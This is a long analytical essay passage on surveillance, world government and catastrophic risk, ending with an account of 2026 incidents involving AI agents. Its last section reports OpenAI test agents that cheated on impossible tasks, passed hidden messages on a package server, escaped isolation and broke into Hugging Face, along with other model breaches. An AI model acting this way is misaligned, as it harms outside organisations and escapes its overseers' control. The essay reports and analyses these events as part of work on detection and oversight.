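Most tyrannies have eventually ended or softened. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether that was luck. He defines totalitarian governments by their ambition to remake human nature, and writes that those of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians.

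Caplan thinks that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but probably would not make totalitarianism last longer. Stalin and Mao were already very secure without cameras in every home, and they ruled until they died, even though millions of their subjects starved. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it.

On Caplan's account, the weak point was succession. After Stalin died, Khrushchev criticised him and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping loosened Mao's system, and Gorbachev's reforms helped bring down the Soviet Union. These men had risen to the top of the party, where surveillance of ordinary citizens would not have exposed them. They could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could try to hide this by cutting itself off, as Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually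 lose a war to them.

A world government would have no rival states to fall behind, and its citizens would have no freer country to envy, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the main political danger. He also worries about technologies that would solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that identify secret sceptics in the party, genetic selection for obedience, or drugs that stop leaders from ageing. Surveillance matters less in his argument than the global authority meant to make every state adopt it.

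He may underestimate surveillance. Cameras that filmed everyone would film senior officials too, and could record an unguarded remark by a future Gorbachev. But sceptics who knew about the cameras would be careful, so a regime would learn much less about what they thought than about what they did.

Artificial intelligence could also make a regime permanent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a few people who controlled the systems could seize and keep power without much help. A monitor that relied on such systems to watch people and enforce its decisions would have fewer people in a position to hold back, as Petrov and Gorbachev did.

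The historical evidence is thin. Caplan acknowledges that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as one case. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without becoming much freer, which supports his view that such a regime can solve the succession problem, at least for a few generations.

Totalitarian government could also make catastrophes harder to detect. During the Great Leap Forward, officials were afraid to report poor harvests, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan accepts that these governments can be very effective against dangers their leaders take seriously. A captured monitor might therefore be good at stopping plots it already knew about but bad at noticing other threats.

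### If the only government fails

When one country decays, others can learn from its mistakes or take over its role. Bostrom admits that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government would face no outside threats, so it could survive even if it did a lot of harm.

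Hanson's larger fear is that such a government might destroy everyone. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that it "might rot, commit civilizational suicide", or prevent people from settling other planets. He does not consider this urgent, because he thinks present forms of government are too incompetent to run the whole world for long. A more competent form would remove that protection and might pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively, such as preserving itself while the population comfortably shrinks towards extinction.

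Some of this rests on a comparison with individual suicide. If a person died in the first month he felt suicidal, he would need 1,000 months in a row without that feeling to live to 83. One reader of Overcoming Bias applied an individual suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Governments are not much like individuals, though. Other readers objected that elections and legislatures slow sudden changes of mood, and that war between states is a more likely way for humanity to kill itself.

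The second objection has some force, as the reader's own figure shows. Suppose ten governments each run the same yearly risk of self-destruction. If each can destroy only its own country, there is practically no chance that all ten will do so within a century. But if each has a weapon that would kill everyone, the chance that at least one uses it within a century is nearly 13 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a single world government. Having many governments protects humanity against stagnation, bad ideology and decay, which can stay local, but not against a weapon that reaches everybody.

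### The weapons that states built

States have so far been much more destructive than private groups. Bostrom writes that the American and Soviet arsenals reached about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and that nobody believes a non-state group has ever had one. He adds that many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, then kept working after Germany had lost.

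This record suggests that a monitor should watch governments at least as closely as it watches people working in garages, though it doesn't refute the worry about "small kills all", which concerns weapons that do not exist yet. Under the Panopticon, each state would instead watch its own citizens. In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, a powerful government has a strong incentive to do something that could devastate civilisation. His example is a world in which the nuclear power that struck first would survive. Such a government might want to strike because it feared that its enemy would, and watching its own citizens would not remove that fear.

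Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might worsen conflict between states, but might also help them check that their rivals were keeping a disarmament treaty. But states have resisted inspection. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic that the treaty banning biological weapons has no system for monitoring compliance. Negotiators spent ten years trying to create one. The talks ended in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support, arguing that the new measures would not reliably catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

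A monitor with authority over governments would watch the right actors. Bostrom's remedy for the first-strike problem is a global institution that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect each state as closely as necessary. But someone would have to create it while several states already have such weapons. Foresight Institute warns that a state that expected a hostile world government might attack before one could form. Bostrom grants that a single superpower becoming strong enough to impose order in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation. Its rivals would have good reason to fear its rise, whatever its intentions.

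### Whether monitoring creates plotters

Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarian government radicalises people, though his evidence is mostly a novel. He argues that if surveillance and policing gradually became totalitarian, more people might come to hate humanity or its rulers, and the extra danger would then seem to justify still more surveillance. He presents this feedback loop as an addition to Bostrom's analysis and recommends efforts to deradicalise people. The novel also contains a counterexample, since the main ally of its character Ye Wenjie is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of environmentalism, not tyranny.

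Northern Ireland provides better evidence that heavy policing can backfire. In August 1971 the authorities began to imprison suspected militants without trial. Soldiers arrested 342 people on the first day, but much of their information was out of date, and the authorities released about a hundred within two days. Political violence killed about 30 people that year before the arrests and about 140 afterward, and many historians believe the arrests helped the Irish Republican Army recruit. The violence was already getting worse, so the arrests cannot explain all the increase. The comparison is also limited because the militants wanted a united Ireland, and people who resent a government rarely want to kill everyone.

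How much radicalisation would matter depends on the weapon. If a government is guarding against a pathogen that needs only one release, and the monitor misses very few attempts, twice as many attempts mean roughly twice the risk. In that case, a monitor that halved the chance of missing each plot but doubled the number of plots would leave the risk about the same. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, which implies that doubling it would add a similar amount, but his estimate averages over many possible weapons.

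### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom first replies that, with the right safeguards, there may be no fundamental obstacle to a monitor that does its official job well and is hard to use for anything else. That seems plausible as engineering, but it is less certain that a government would choose such a monitor. Foresight Institute recounts that the NSA developed a prototype, ThinThread, that would have kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect them, but then replaced it with a system without that protection.

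He also argues that a well-meaning project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis. The NSA's telephone-records programme supports his argument. It began on the president's authority alone, within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and the government did not get a court's approval until 2006. A calmer government might have gone to the court first. But a system built in calm times is still there when the next crisis comes, and a frightened government can remove its safeguards much faster than it could have built the system.

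Bostrom says some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who describes the choice as "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Wright imagines an international inspector who searches freezers for anthrax only when there is evidence against the owner. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", because a world government might impose much greater burdens and provide less protection.

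A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* replies that people notice the harm governments do and overlook the harm of having no government. He claims that Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than the lack of a government does in Somalia. Even if that were true, it would help little here, because the alternative to a world monitor is a world of many governments, most of which are much better than either Stalin's or none.

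### A break-even sum

The two sides would have to agree on how much central monitoring reduces the risk of catastrophe, how much it raises the risk of permanent tyranny, and how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2 per cent to 0.05 per cent, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points, and that permanent tyranny would be 80 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. If monitoring adds a yearly tyranny risk of *t*, the added harm is equivalent to a catastrophe risk of 0.8 × *t*. This harm cancels the benefit when *t* is 0.15 / 0.8, or about 0.19 per cent.

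It would therefore be worth accepting a tyranny risk of 0.1 per cent a year, but not 0.2 per cent. The table shows the results over a century. In the combined loss, each tyranny counts as 0.8 of a catastrophe.

| Over 100 years | No monitor | Monitor, tyranny risk 0.1% a year | Monitor, tyranny risk 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 18.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Chance of permanent tyranny | 0% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
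| Combined loss | 18.1% | 12.1% | 18.6% |

Nobody knows any of these numbers, but Caplan has published a guess about one. In a post on Econlib (2008), he repeats his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005 per cent a year. The guess covers futures with and without a world monitor, so the risk with one should be higher. But even if a monitor made such a government ten times as likely, raising the chance to 50 per cent over the thousand years, the yearly risk would be about 0.07 per cent, well below the break-even point.

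So Caplan's fear of tyranny would not justify rejecting monitoring if the catastrophe risk were as high as in the example, but he thinks it is much lower. Nuclear war is the only danger in the book that gives him pause, and he doubts that any of the others threatens his readers' lives more than air travel does. He warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. If the catastrophe risk were 0.002 per cent a year, and monitoring still removed three-quarters of it, a tyranny risk of 0.002 per cent would be slightly too high to justify monitoring.

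If the tyranny would be permanent, how bad it would be matters less than the yearly risks. The break-even risk would be 0.3 per cent if the tyranny were half as bad as the catastrophe, and 0.15 per cent if it were equally bad. That is a factor of two, while the guesses about yearly risks could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Whether the tyranny is permanent makes a large difference. If the regime fell after a century and civilisation recovered, the tyranny might be only 5 per cent as bad as the catastrophe, and monitoring could be worthwhile even if the risk of tyranny were nearly 3 per cent a year.

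The result therefore depends mostly on how much catastrophe risk a monitor would remove and how much tyranny risk it would add. Only the added tyranny risk counts, because a world without a monitor could also become a permanent tyranny. If the risk of that were already 0.05 per cent a year, the tyranny risk with a monitor could be as high as 0.24 per cent a year before monitoring stopped being worthwhile. Bostrom's argument for building calmly implies that a monitor might even reduce the risk of tyranny. People can probably do more to change the added tyranny risk than the reduction in catastrophe risk, because the added risk depends on who controls the monitor, what weapons it has and whether anyone else can switch it off.

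## Arrangements that combine many observers with shared rules

Several designs divide a monitor's work among parties that follow common rules, to make the monitor harder to capture. Two already operate, one for asteroids and one for DNA orders. The rest are proposals, some with little detail.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and astronomers search for such asteroids without any central command. Hundreds of observatories, some of them run by amateurs, report the positions of moving objects to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Groups at NASA, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Pisa then each calculate the orbits and the chances of an impact, and compare their answers. As in the test-ban network, one center collects the data and several groups assess it separately.

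In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, a rock about 60 metres across that could destroy a city.

| Date | What astronomers reported |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Discovery |
| 27 January 2025 | The chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passes 1% |
| 18 February 2025 | The chance peaks at 3.1% |
| 24 February 2025 | The chance is down to 0.004% |
| June 2025 | The chance of hitting the Moon instead reaches 4.3% |
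| February 2026 | New observations rule out the Moon as well |

Under a rule agreed in advance, a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid hitting Earth triggers a formal warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent one about asteroid 2024 YR4 to the UN's space office on 29 January 2025. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the procedure was more than a decade old and nobody had used it before.

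The chance of an impact rose before it fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be. Astronomers knew only that in December 2032 it would be somewhere along a long, thin strip of space that included the Earth. If, for simplicity, we treat every point on the strip as equally likely, the chance of an impact is the Earth's share of the strip. The Earth is about 12,756 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1.3 per cent of a strip a million kilometres long and 3.1 per cent of one 410,000 kilometres long. Each new observation shortened the strip, so the Earth's share grew until the strip no longer included the Earth. Many false alarms about asteroids follow this pattern.

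This false alarm did little harm, because the date was nearly eight years away and nobody had to do anything drastic while the estimate was high. Petrov had only minutes to decide. A network can publish doubtful warnings without much harm when there is plenty of time to check them.

Whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon took longer to settle. Most astronomers expected no better data until the asteroid came back into view in 2028. But two researchers, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might find it sooner and applied to use it (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). ESA's and NASA's asteroid centres planned the observations with the telescope's team, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. The asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres.

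The main weakness is that all telescopes on the ground share a blind spot. Adding more of them doesn't help to find faint objects that are close to the Sun in the sky. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after it had passed closest to the Earth. In 2013 a smaller rock came from the Sun's direction without warning and exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring more than a thousand people. NASA is building an infrared space telescope that can search closer to the Sun, which should help more than another hundred telescopes on the ground.

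Nobody has clear responsibility for deflecting an asteroid. Space agencies advise one another on how to do it, but each government decides for itself whether to launch anything. Still, astronomers think they have found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. A system of many watchers has therefore worked well for detecting at least one real threat to civilisation, though detection is much easier when nobody is trying to conceal the threat.

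### Screening orders for DNA

People who misuse biology may well hide, but they may also need to buy custom DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that a company like his first compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence raises a concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to make the DNA. Each company therefore detects, assesses and acts on suspicious orders itself.

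Most of this screening has been voluntary. Gammack complains that suppliers who skip the checks save money and may win the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first American guidance to 2010. The government later made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order in 2025 withdrew that requirement and left the rules uncertain.

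The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, use approved screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job the software has not authorised. NIST, a federal standards agency, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers with staged orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

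The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not bind buyers who use private money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts whether NIST will have enough money to do the work. A Senate bill would go further and direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former officials asked for much the same in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

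The main weakness is in pooling information. Two orders may each look harmless but be suspicious together, and if they go to different companies, neither company sees both. This is the case of the two poolers who hold five clues each and never share them. The companies are competitors, so they have good commercial reasons not to share their customer lists. The new policy will bring flagged orders to the FBI's attention, but an order has to look suspicious by itself before anyone flags it.

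Coverage is also incomplete. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent of providers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that a bad actor should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy would be sensible, despite the loss of outside criticism. If the 90 per cent applied only to the companies that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face effective screening 72 per cent of the time. That would be much better than an honour system, but far less reliable than Bostrom's argument requires.

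### Monitors that watch one another

In the Foresight Institute chapter that rejects world government, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose a much more ambitious arrangement, an "active shield", which is a network of sensors and machines that detects an attack and stops it automatically. Theirs would be "multipolar", meaning that several independent powers would each run part of it. Every part would watch the world and the other parts, and if one went rogue, the rest would combine to shut it down. They want these monitors to be mutually suspicious so that nobody has to assume any of them is incorruptible.

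The sensors would encrypt their recordings and reveal nothing unless they detected a sign of danger that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Foresight Institute, borrowing from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows its handler whether a bag contains explosives but not what else is inside. In the full design, sensing and acting are spread across many participants, the pooled data stay encrypted, and most judgments follow an agreed rule.

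An early step would be to put recorders in armed drones and release the footage after a delay. Under this proposal, the delay could be as long as 20 years at first, and the aim would be to shorten it later.

They openly acknowledge the drawbacks. The monitoring would take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels", and homes might no longer be private. If one monitor secretly leaked its recordings, the others might never know, because a leak isn't visible in the way an attack is. The automatic rule also depends on accurate evidence. Software can check that it has followed the rule correctly, but it can't check that the readings from a sensor in somebody's basement are accurate, which programmers call the oracle problem.

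Mutual suspicion also has limits that the chapter doesn't work out. Computer scientists proved in the early 1980s that when members of a group can tell different lies to different colleagues, and nobody can prove who said what, the honest members are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the group is dishonest. Seven monitors could cope with two liars but not three. The chapter also proposes that everyone deploy the same open-source rules, so a mistake in those rules would give every monitor the same blind spot, although openness gives critics a chance to find the mistake first.

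The hardest problem may be the transition to an active shield. If one country were about to switch on a working shield, its rivals might strike first, as they might against an emerging world government. The book offers no simple answer to this and expresses a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. In *Gaming the Future*, a shorter version of the book, Duettmann (2024) concedes that such systems are hard to envision but expects them to grow out of existing ones, such as the cameras in people's phones.

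### Learning one fact and nothing else

The encryption in that design is an example of structured transparency, which means arranging the flow of information so that each party learns only what it is entitled to know. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* gives the example of secret ballots, which do this without computers, since everyone learns who won but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. Bostrom suggests using structured transparency to make surveillance harder to abuse.

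*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask and colleagues, 2020) identifies three problems with ordinary information sharing. People who receive information can copy it and use it for something else. Sharing one fact can also reveal others, as when somebody shows a driving licence to prove her age and reveals her address. And an inspector appointed to prevent abuse also learns too much, so the inspector needs oversight too.

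Cryptography can help with all three. *Privacy-Preserving Data Governance* (Wong 2024) explains multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. Two of the DNA suppliers, for example, could each list the customers whose orders were odd but not odd enough to refuse. They could then use a simple version of this method to find out whether anyone is on both lists, without revealing the other names.

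1. Both companies turn each name into a number by the same public method. Say that one customer's number is 2.
2. Each company chooses a secret number and raises every entry on its list to that power. If the secrets are 3 and 5, the first company gets 2³ = 8 and the second gets 2⁵ = 32.
3. They exchange these results, and each raises what it receives to its own secret power. The second company turns 8 into 8⁵ = 32,768, and the first turns 32 into 32³ = 32,768.
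4. Each sends the results back in the order they arrived, and they compare them. A customer on both lists produces the same final number twice, so each company can tell which of its own customers matched.

With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards by taking roots. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes working backwards practically impossible. The companies still learn how long each other's lists are, but not who else is on them.

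Suppliers could notice a shared customer by comparing their records in encrypted form, without handing them to a central office. The companies or the police would then judge any match and decide what to do.

The method can also help oversee the authorities. In a letter to the American government about privacy technology, Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler (2022) cite earlier work that applied a version of it to foreign-intelligence surveillance. That version could help estimate, without revealing anyone's identity, how many people an agency had surveilled by accident.

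The main weakness is that the mathematics protects the lists but doesn't check whether they contain only the names they should. If an agency secretly put every citizen on its list, a comparison with a supplier would reveal all the supplier's customers. A court could prevent this by approving each name, but then the protection depends on the court. Trask and colleagues propose a framework with five parts, which include checks on the inputs and on who may change the rules. They don't claim that the tools are complete solutions.

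There is also a political objection to privacy-preserving techniques. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian argue in *You Still See Me* that these techniques have enabled organisations to extract more data, and of new kinds, while claiming to comply with privacy law. That seems a serious danger here, because a government might well get voters to accept encrypted cameras in their bedrooms when they would have refused ordinary ones.

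### Surveillance that protects liberty

Michael Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proof where possible. The benefits would have to include privacy and the freedom to pursue most science and technology.

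Nielsen's evidence that this is worth trying is that some existing surveillance has done less harm than he expected. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses seem rare. He acknowledges that abuses happen and doesn't offer Apple or the NSA as a model. This evidence is fairly weak, because Apple can't arrest anyone, and the Stasi's files were dangerous largely because the Stasi could act on them.

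His remark that surveillance is naturally a monopoly is a challenge to every design with many watchers. He gives no detailed argument for it, but one likely reason is that records are more useful together. A monitor with 1,000 records can compare 499,500 pairs of them. Ten monitors with 100 records each can compare only 49,500 pairs in total, so they miss about nine-tenths of the possible connections. That would push rival monitors to merge.

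But this is a reason to pool information jointly, and it doesn't justify having the same body judge the results or command the police. Rivals can also sometimes find a connection without merging their files, by comparing encrypted lists.

Nielsen proposes a goal and leaves the design for later, so the proposal doesn't specify who would sense threats, pool the information, judge it or act on it. The lack of a design is also its main weakness. A system that detected every catastrophic threat and never oppressed anybody would settle the dispute, if someone could build it.

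### Protecting people so that less needs watching

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a different approach in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power to attack or control them. Against pathogens, these include better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. Each building would protect its own occupants, and nobody would need to judge who might be planning an attack. It would still help to monitor sewage or air, but the aim would be to detect pathogens rather than suspicious people.

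Imperfect protection can stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink. Suppose masks prevent half of infections and filtered air prevents half of the remainder. Each infected person then infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each would normally infect six others, the same measures reduce the average only to 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing.

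Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about the strategy because some weapons, including biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines, which a new pathogen might evade. It is a weaker objection to filtering air, because filters remove particles whether or not anyone has identified them. However, filters do not protect against bombs or pathogens that spread through food or insects.

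Someone also has to pay for protective measures. A shopkeeper who cleans the air in her shop protects every customer's family but gets only a small part of the benefit, so she will probably buy less filtration than would be best for everyone. Nielsen points out that Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. Governments could tax dangerous technologies or subsidise protective ones, but they would first have to agree on which are which.

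### Many centres under common rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources such as fisheries and irrigation water without selling them off or handing them to a central government. Governance is polycentric when several decision-making bodies can each make and enforce rules within a common framework. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers near Valencia, Spain, who take turns drawing irrigation water. The next farmer waits by the canal for the previous one to finish, so he notices at once if his neighbour takes too much. Watching takes almost no extra effort, because he is already there for his own water.

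Her earlier work on American police is closer to the subject. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found that small departments around Indianapolis generally served residents better than the large city force did in similar neighbourhoods. Later research found that larger organisations had an advantage in specialised services such as crime laboratories. This fits the difference between sensing, which often depends on local knowledge, and technical judging, which may need equipment that a small body can't afford.

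In biology, a polycentric system might let laboratories, professional bodies and governments each inspect their own members and act against offenders. They would share a minimum standard and pass on reports that concerned more than one of them. DNA synthesis screening is moving in this direction. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and recommends aligning the American rules with international standards.

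The main weakness is that Ostrom's best cases depend on repetition. A farmer who steals water today has to face his neighbours tomorrow, and they can fine him a little at first and more if he steals again. A plot that kills everyone happens only once. The farmers also all needed the canal, whereas someone who wants to destroy civilisation has no stake in preserving what the others share.

### A lone expert in a country that refuses

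All of these designs look better when everyone cooperates. Suppose instead that a trained biologist, working alone at home, intends to release a pathogen that would spread around the world. He uses equipment that many laboratories own for legitimate reasons. He tells nobody his plan, and his government has refused to join any monitoring scheme.

| Design | Would it find him beforehand? | Would it limit the harm? | Does it need sensors in homes? |
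|---|---|---|---|
| A network like the asteroid watchers' | No | No | No |
| DNA screening | Only if he orders from a company that screens | No | No |
| Active shields | Only if other powers get sensors into his country | Perhaps | Yes |
| Structured transparency | Only if someone else has recorded something suspicious | No | Yes, to find him at home |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | It is meant to, but nobody has designed it | Perhaps | Probably |
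| Defensive acceleration | No | Yes, if the defences are in place | No |
| Polycentric governance | Only if somebody close to him tells an outsider | A little | No |

The astronomers' methods can't detect someone making a pathogen, because nothing he does is visible from a distance. DNA screening has a better chance, since it can reach across a border without the foreign government's consent. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, but a supplier that sells only at home doesn't have that incentive. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, so an American rule leaves a large part of the industry to other governments. Screening also can't find someone who already has what he needs.

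Active shields could in principle catch him, but only if somebody installed the sensors against his government's wishes, which might mean a war. Structured transparency would make those sensors less intrusive by using encryption to control who learns what they record, so that they reveal only the forbidden activity. The sensors would still have to be in his house.

People might notice even a lone expert without any sensors, because he was once a student and probably has relatives or former colleagues, some of them abroad. A polycentric system gives them several places to report a worry, so his government can't block every route. But a neighbour who knows no biology would have little to report, and one who does know some might be afraid to contact foreigners. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet weapons programme only after he left the country.

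Defensive acceleration is the only design that doesn't depend on finding the attacker, and it can protect people without his government's permission. People in countries with clean air and stored masks would be safer whatever his neighbours did, though people in his own country might not be. Defensive acceleration doesn't prevent the release, but if the defences held, one release would no longer be enough to kill billions.

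A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how much the defences matter. Suppose that in a cooperating country screening stops 70 per cent of attempts, acquaintances report half of the rest, and defences contain 80 per cent of releases. If these chances are independent, 3 per cent of attempts end in catastrophe. If a refusing country has no screening, acquaintances there report only 10 per cent of attempts, and the defences work just as well, 18 per cent of attempts end in catastrophe.

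| | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating country | 3% | 26% |
| Refusing country | 18% | 86% |
| Refusing country, defences contain 99% of releases | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Better defences make up for most of what the refusing country doesn't do, but even in the last row the risk is well above the 1 per cent used earlier to judge Bostrom's Panopticon. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an expert who understood the defences would choose a pathogen they handled badly.

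None of these designs reliably catches this man without the intrusive sensing that most of the authors hoped to avoid. Screening or a worried colleague might catch him, but only if he makes a purchase or lets something slip. The Panopticon would not catch him either unless some outside power forced his government to accept it. A defender of central command can say that this is why the world needs such a power. The case for central command then rests on that power's ability to coerce an unwilling state, because once the sensors were inside the house, several independent monitors could read them as well as one could.

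## Detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems

The most advanced AI systems run on computers that a few companies own or rent, so monitoring them doesn't require sensors in anyone's home. Those companies can record every command a system issues, and often the reasoning it writes out first. If central monitoring can work anywhere, it should work here. Yet in July 2026, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company, which noticed before OpenAI did.

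### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages, and they also reached the internet through that server. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

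Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alarm about unusual activity on its own network went off on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

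OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, and the two parts were connected because somebody asked a routine question. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days earlier.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table sets the attack beside other incidents of 2026. The ranges are for incidents dated only by month.

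| Began | What happened | Who brought it to light | Days until the developer knew | Days until outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's models began breaching outside organisations during tests, three in all | Anthropic, on 30 July | At most 120 | 91–120 |
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on the package server | A team at OpenAI | About 13 | 84 |
| June | An incident involved OpenAI's systems and Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI, apparently | 32–91 | 72–101, when the government was told |
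| 26 June | Agents took control of the package server | OpenAI's monitoring | 1 for the first alert, 9 for the full compromise | 40 |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 | 5 for the break-in, 10 for its source |
| 19 July | Agents spread through OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring | Same day | 17 |

Outsiders revealed two more cases. Google confirmed an incident of its own only after the press reported it. In the other case, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

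The outsiders who noticed something directly were mostly people the agents had tried to use or attack. Hugging Face had an intruder in its computers, and the maintainer saw bad code. Neither could have seen agents passing notes inside OpenAI in May. OpenAI's monitoring twice detected trouble on its own network within about a day, but missed an attack its agents were carrying out on someone else. The table can't show which side is better overall, because it leaves out every incident that nobody noticed.

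A developer's knowledge can take a long time to reach anyone else. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. At a security conference on 5 August, the public heard about the May messages and the trouble on OpenAI's network. One disclosure may also prompt others. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists disclosures from two other AI laboratories among the responses to the July attack, and those companies may have spoken up because Hugging Face, the victim, had done so.

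### Warnings that stayed inside the company

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack before it began. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

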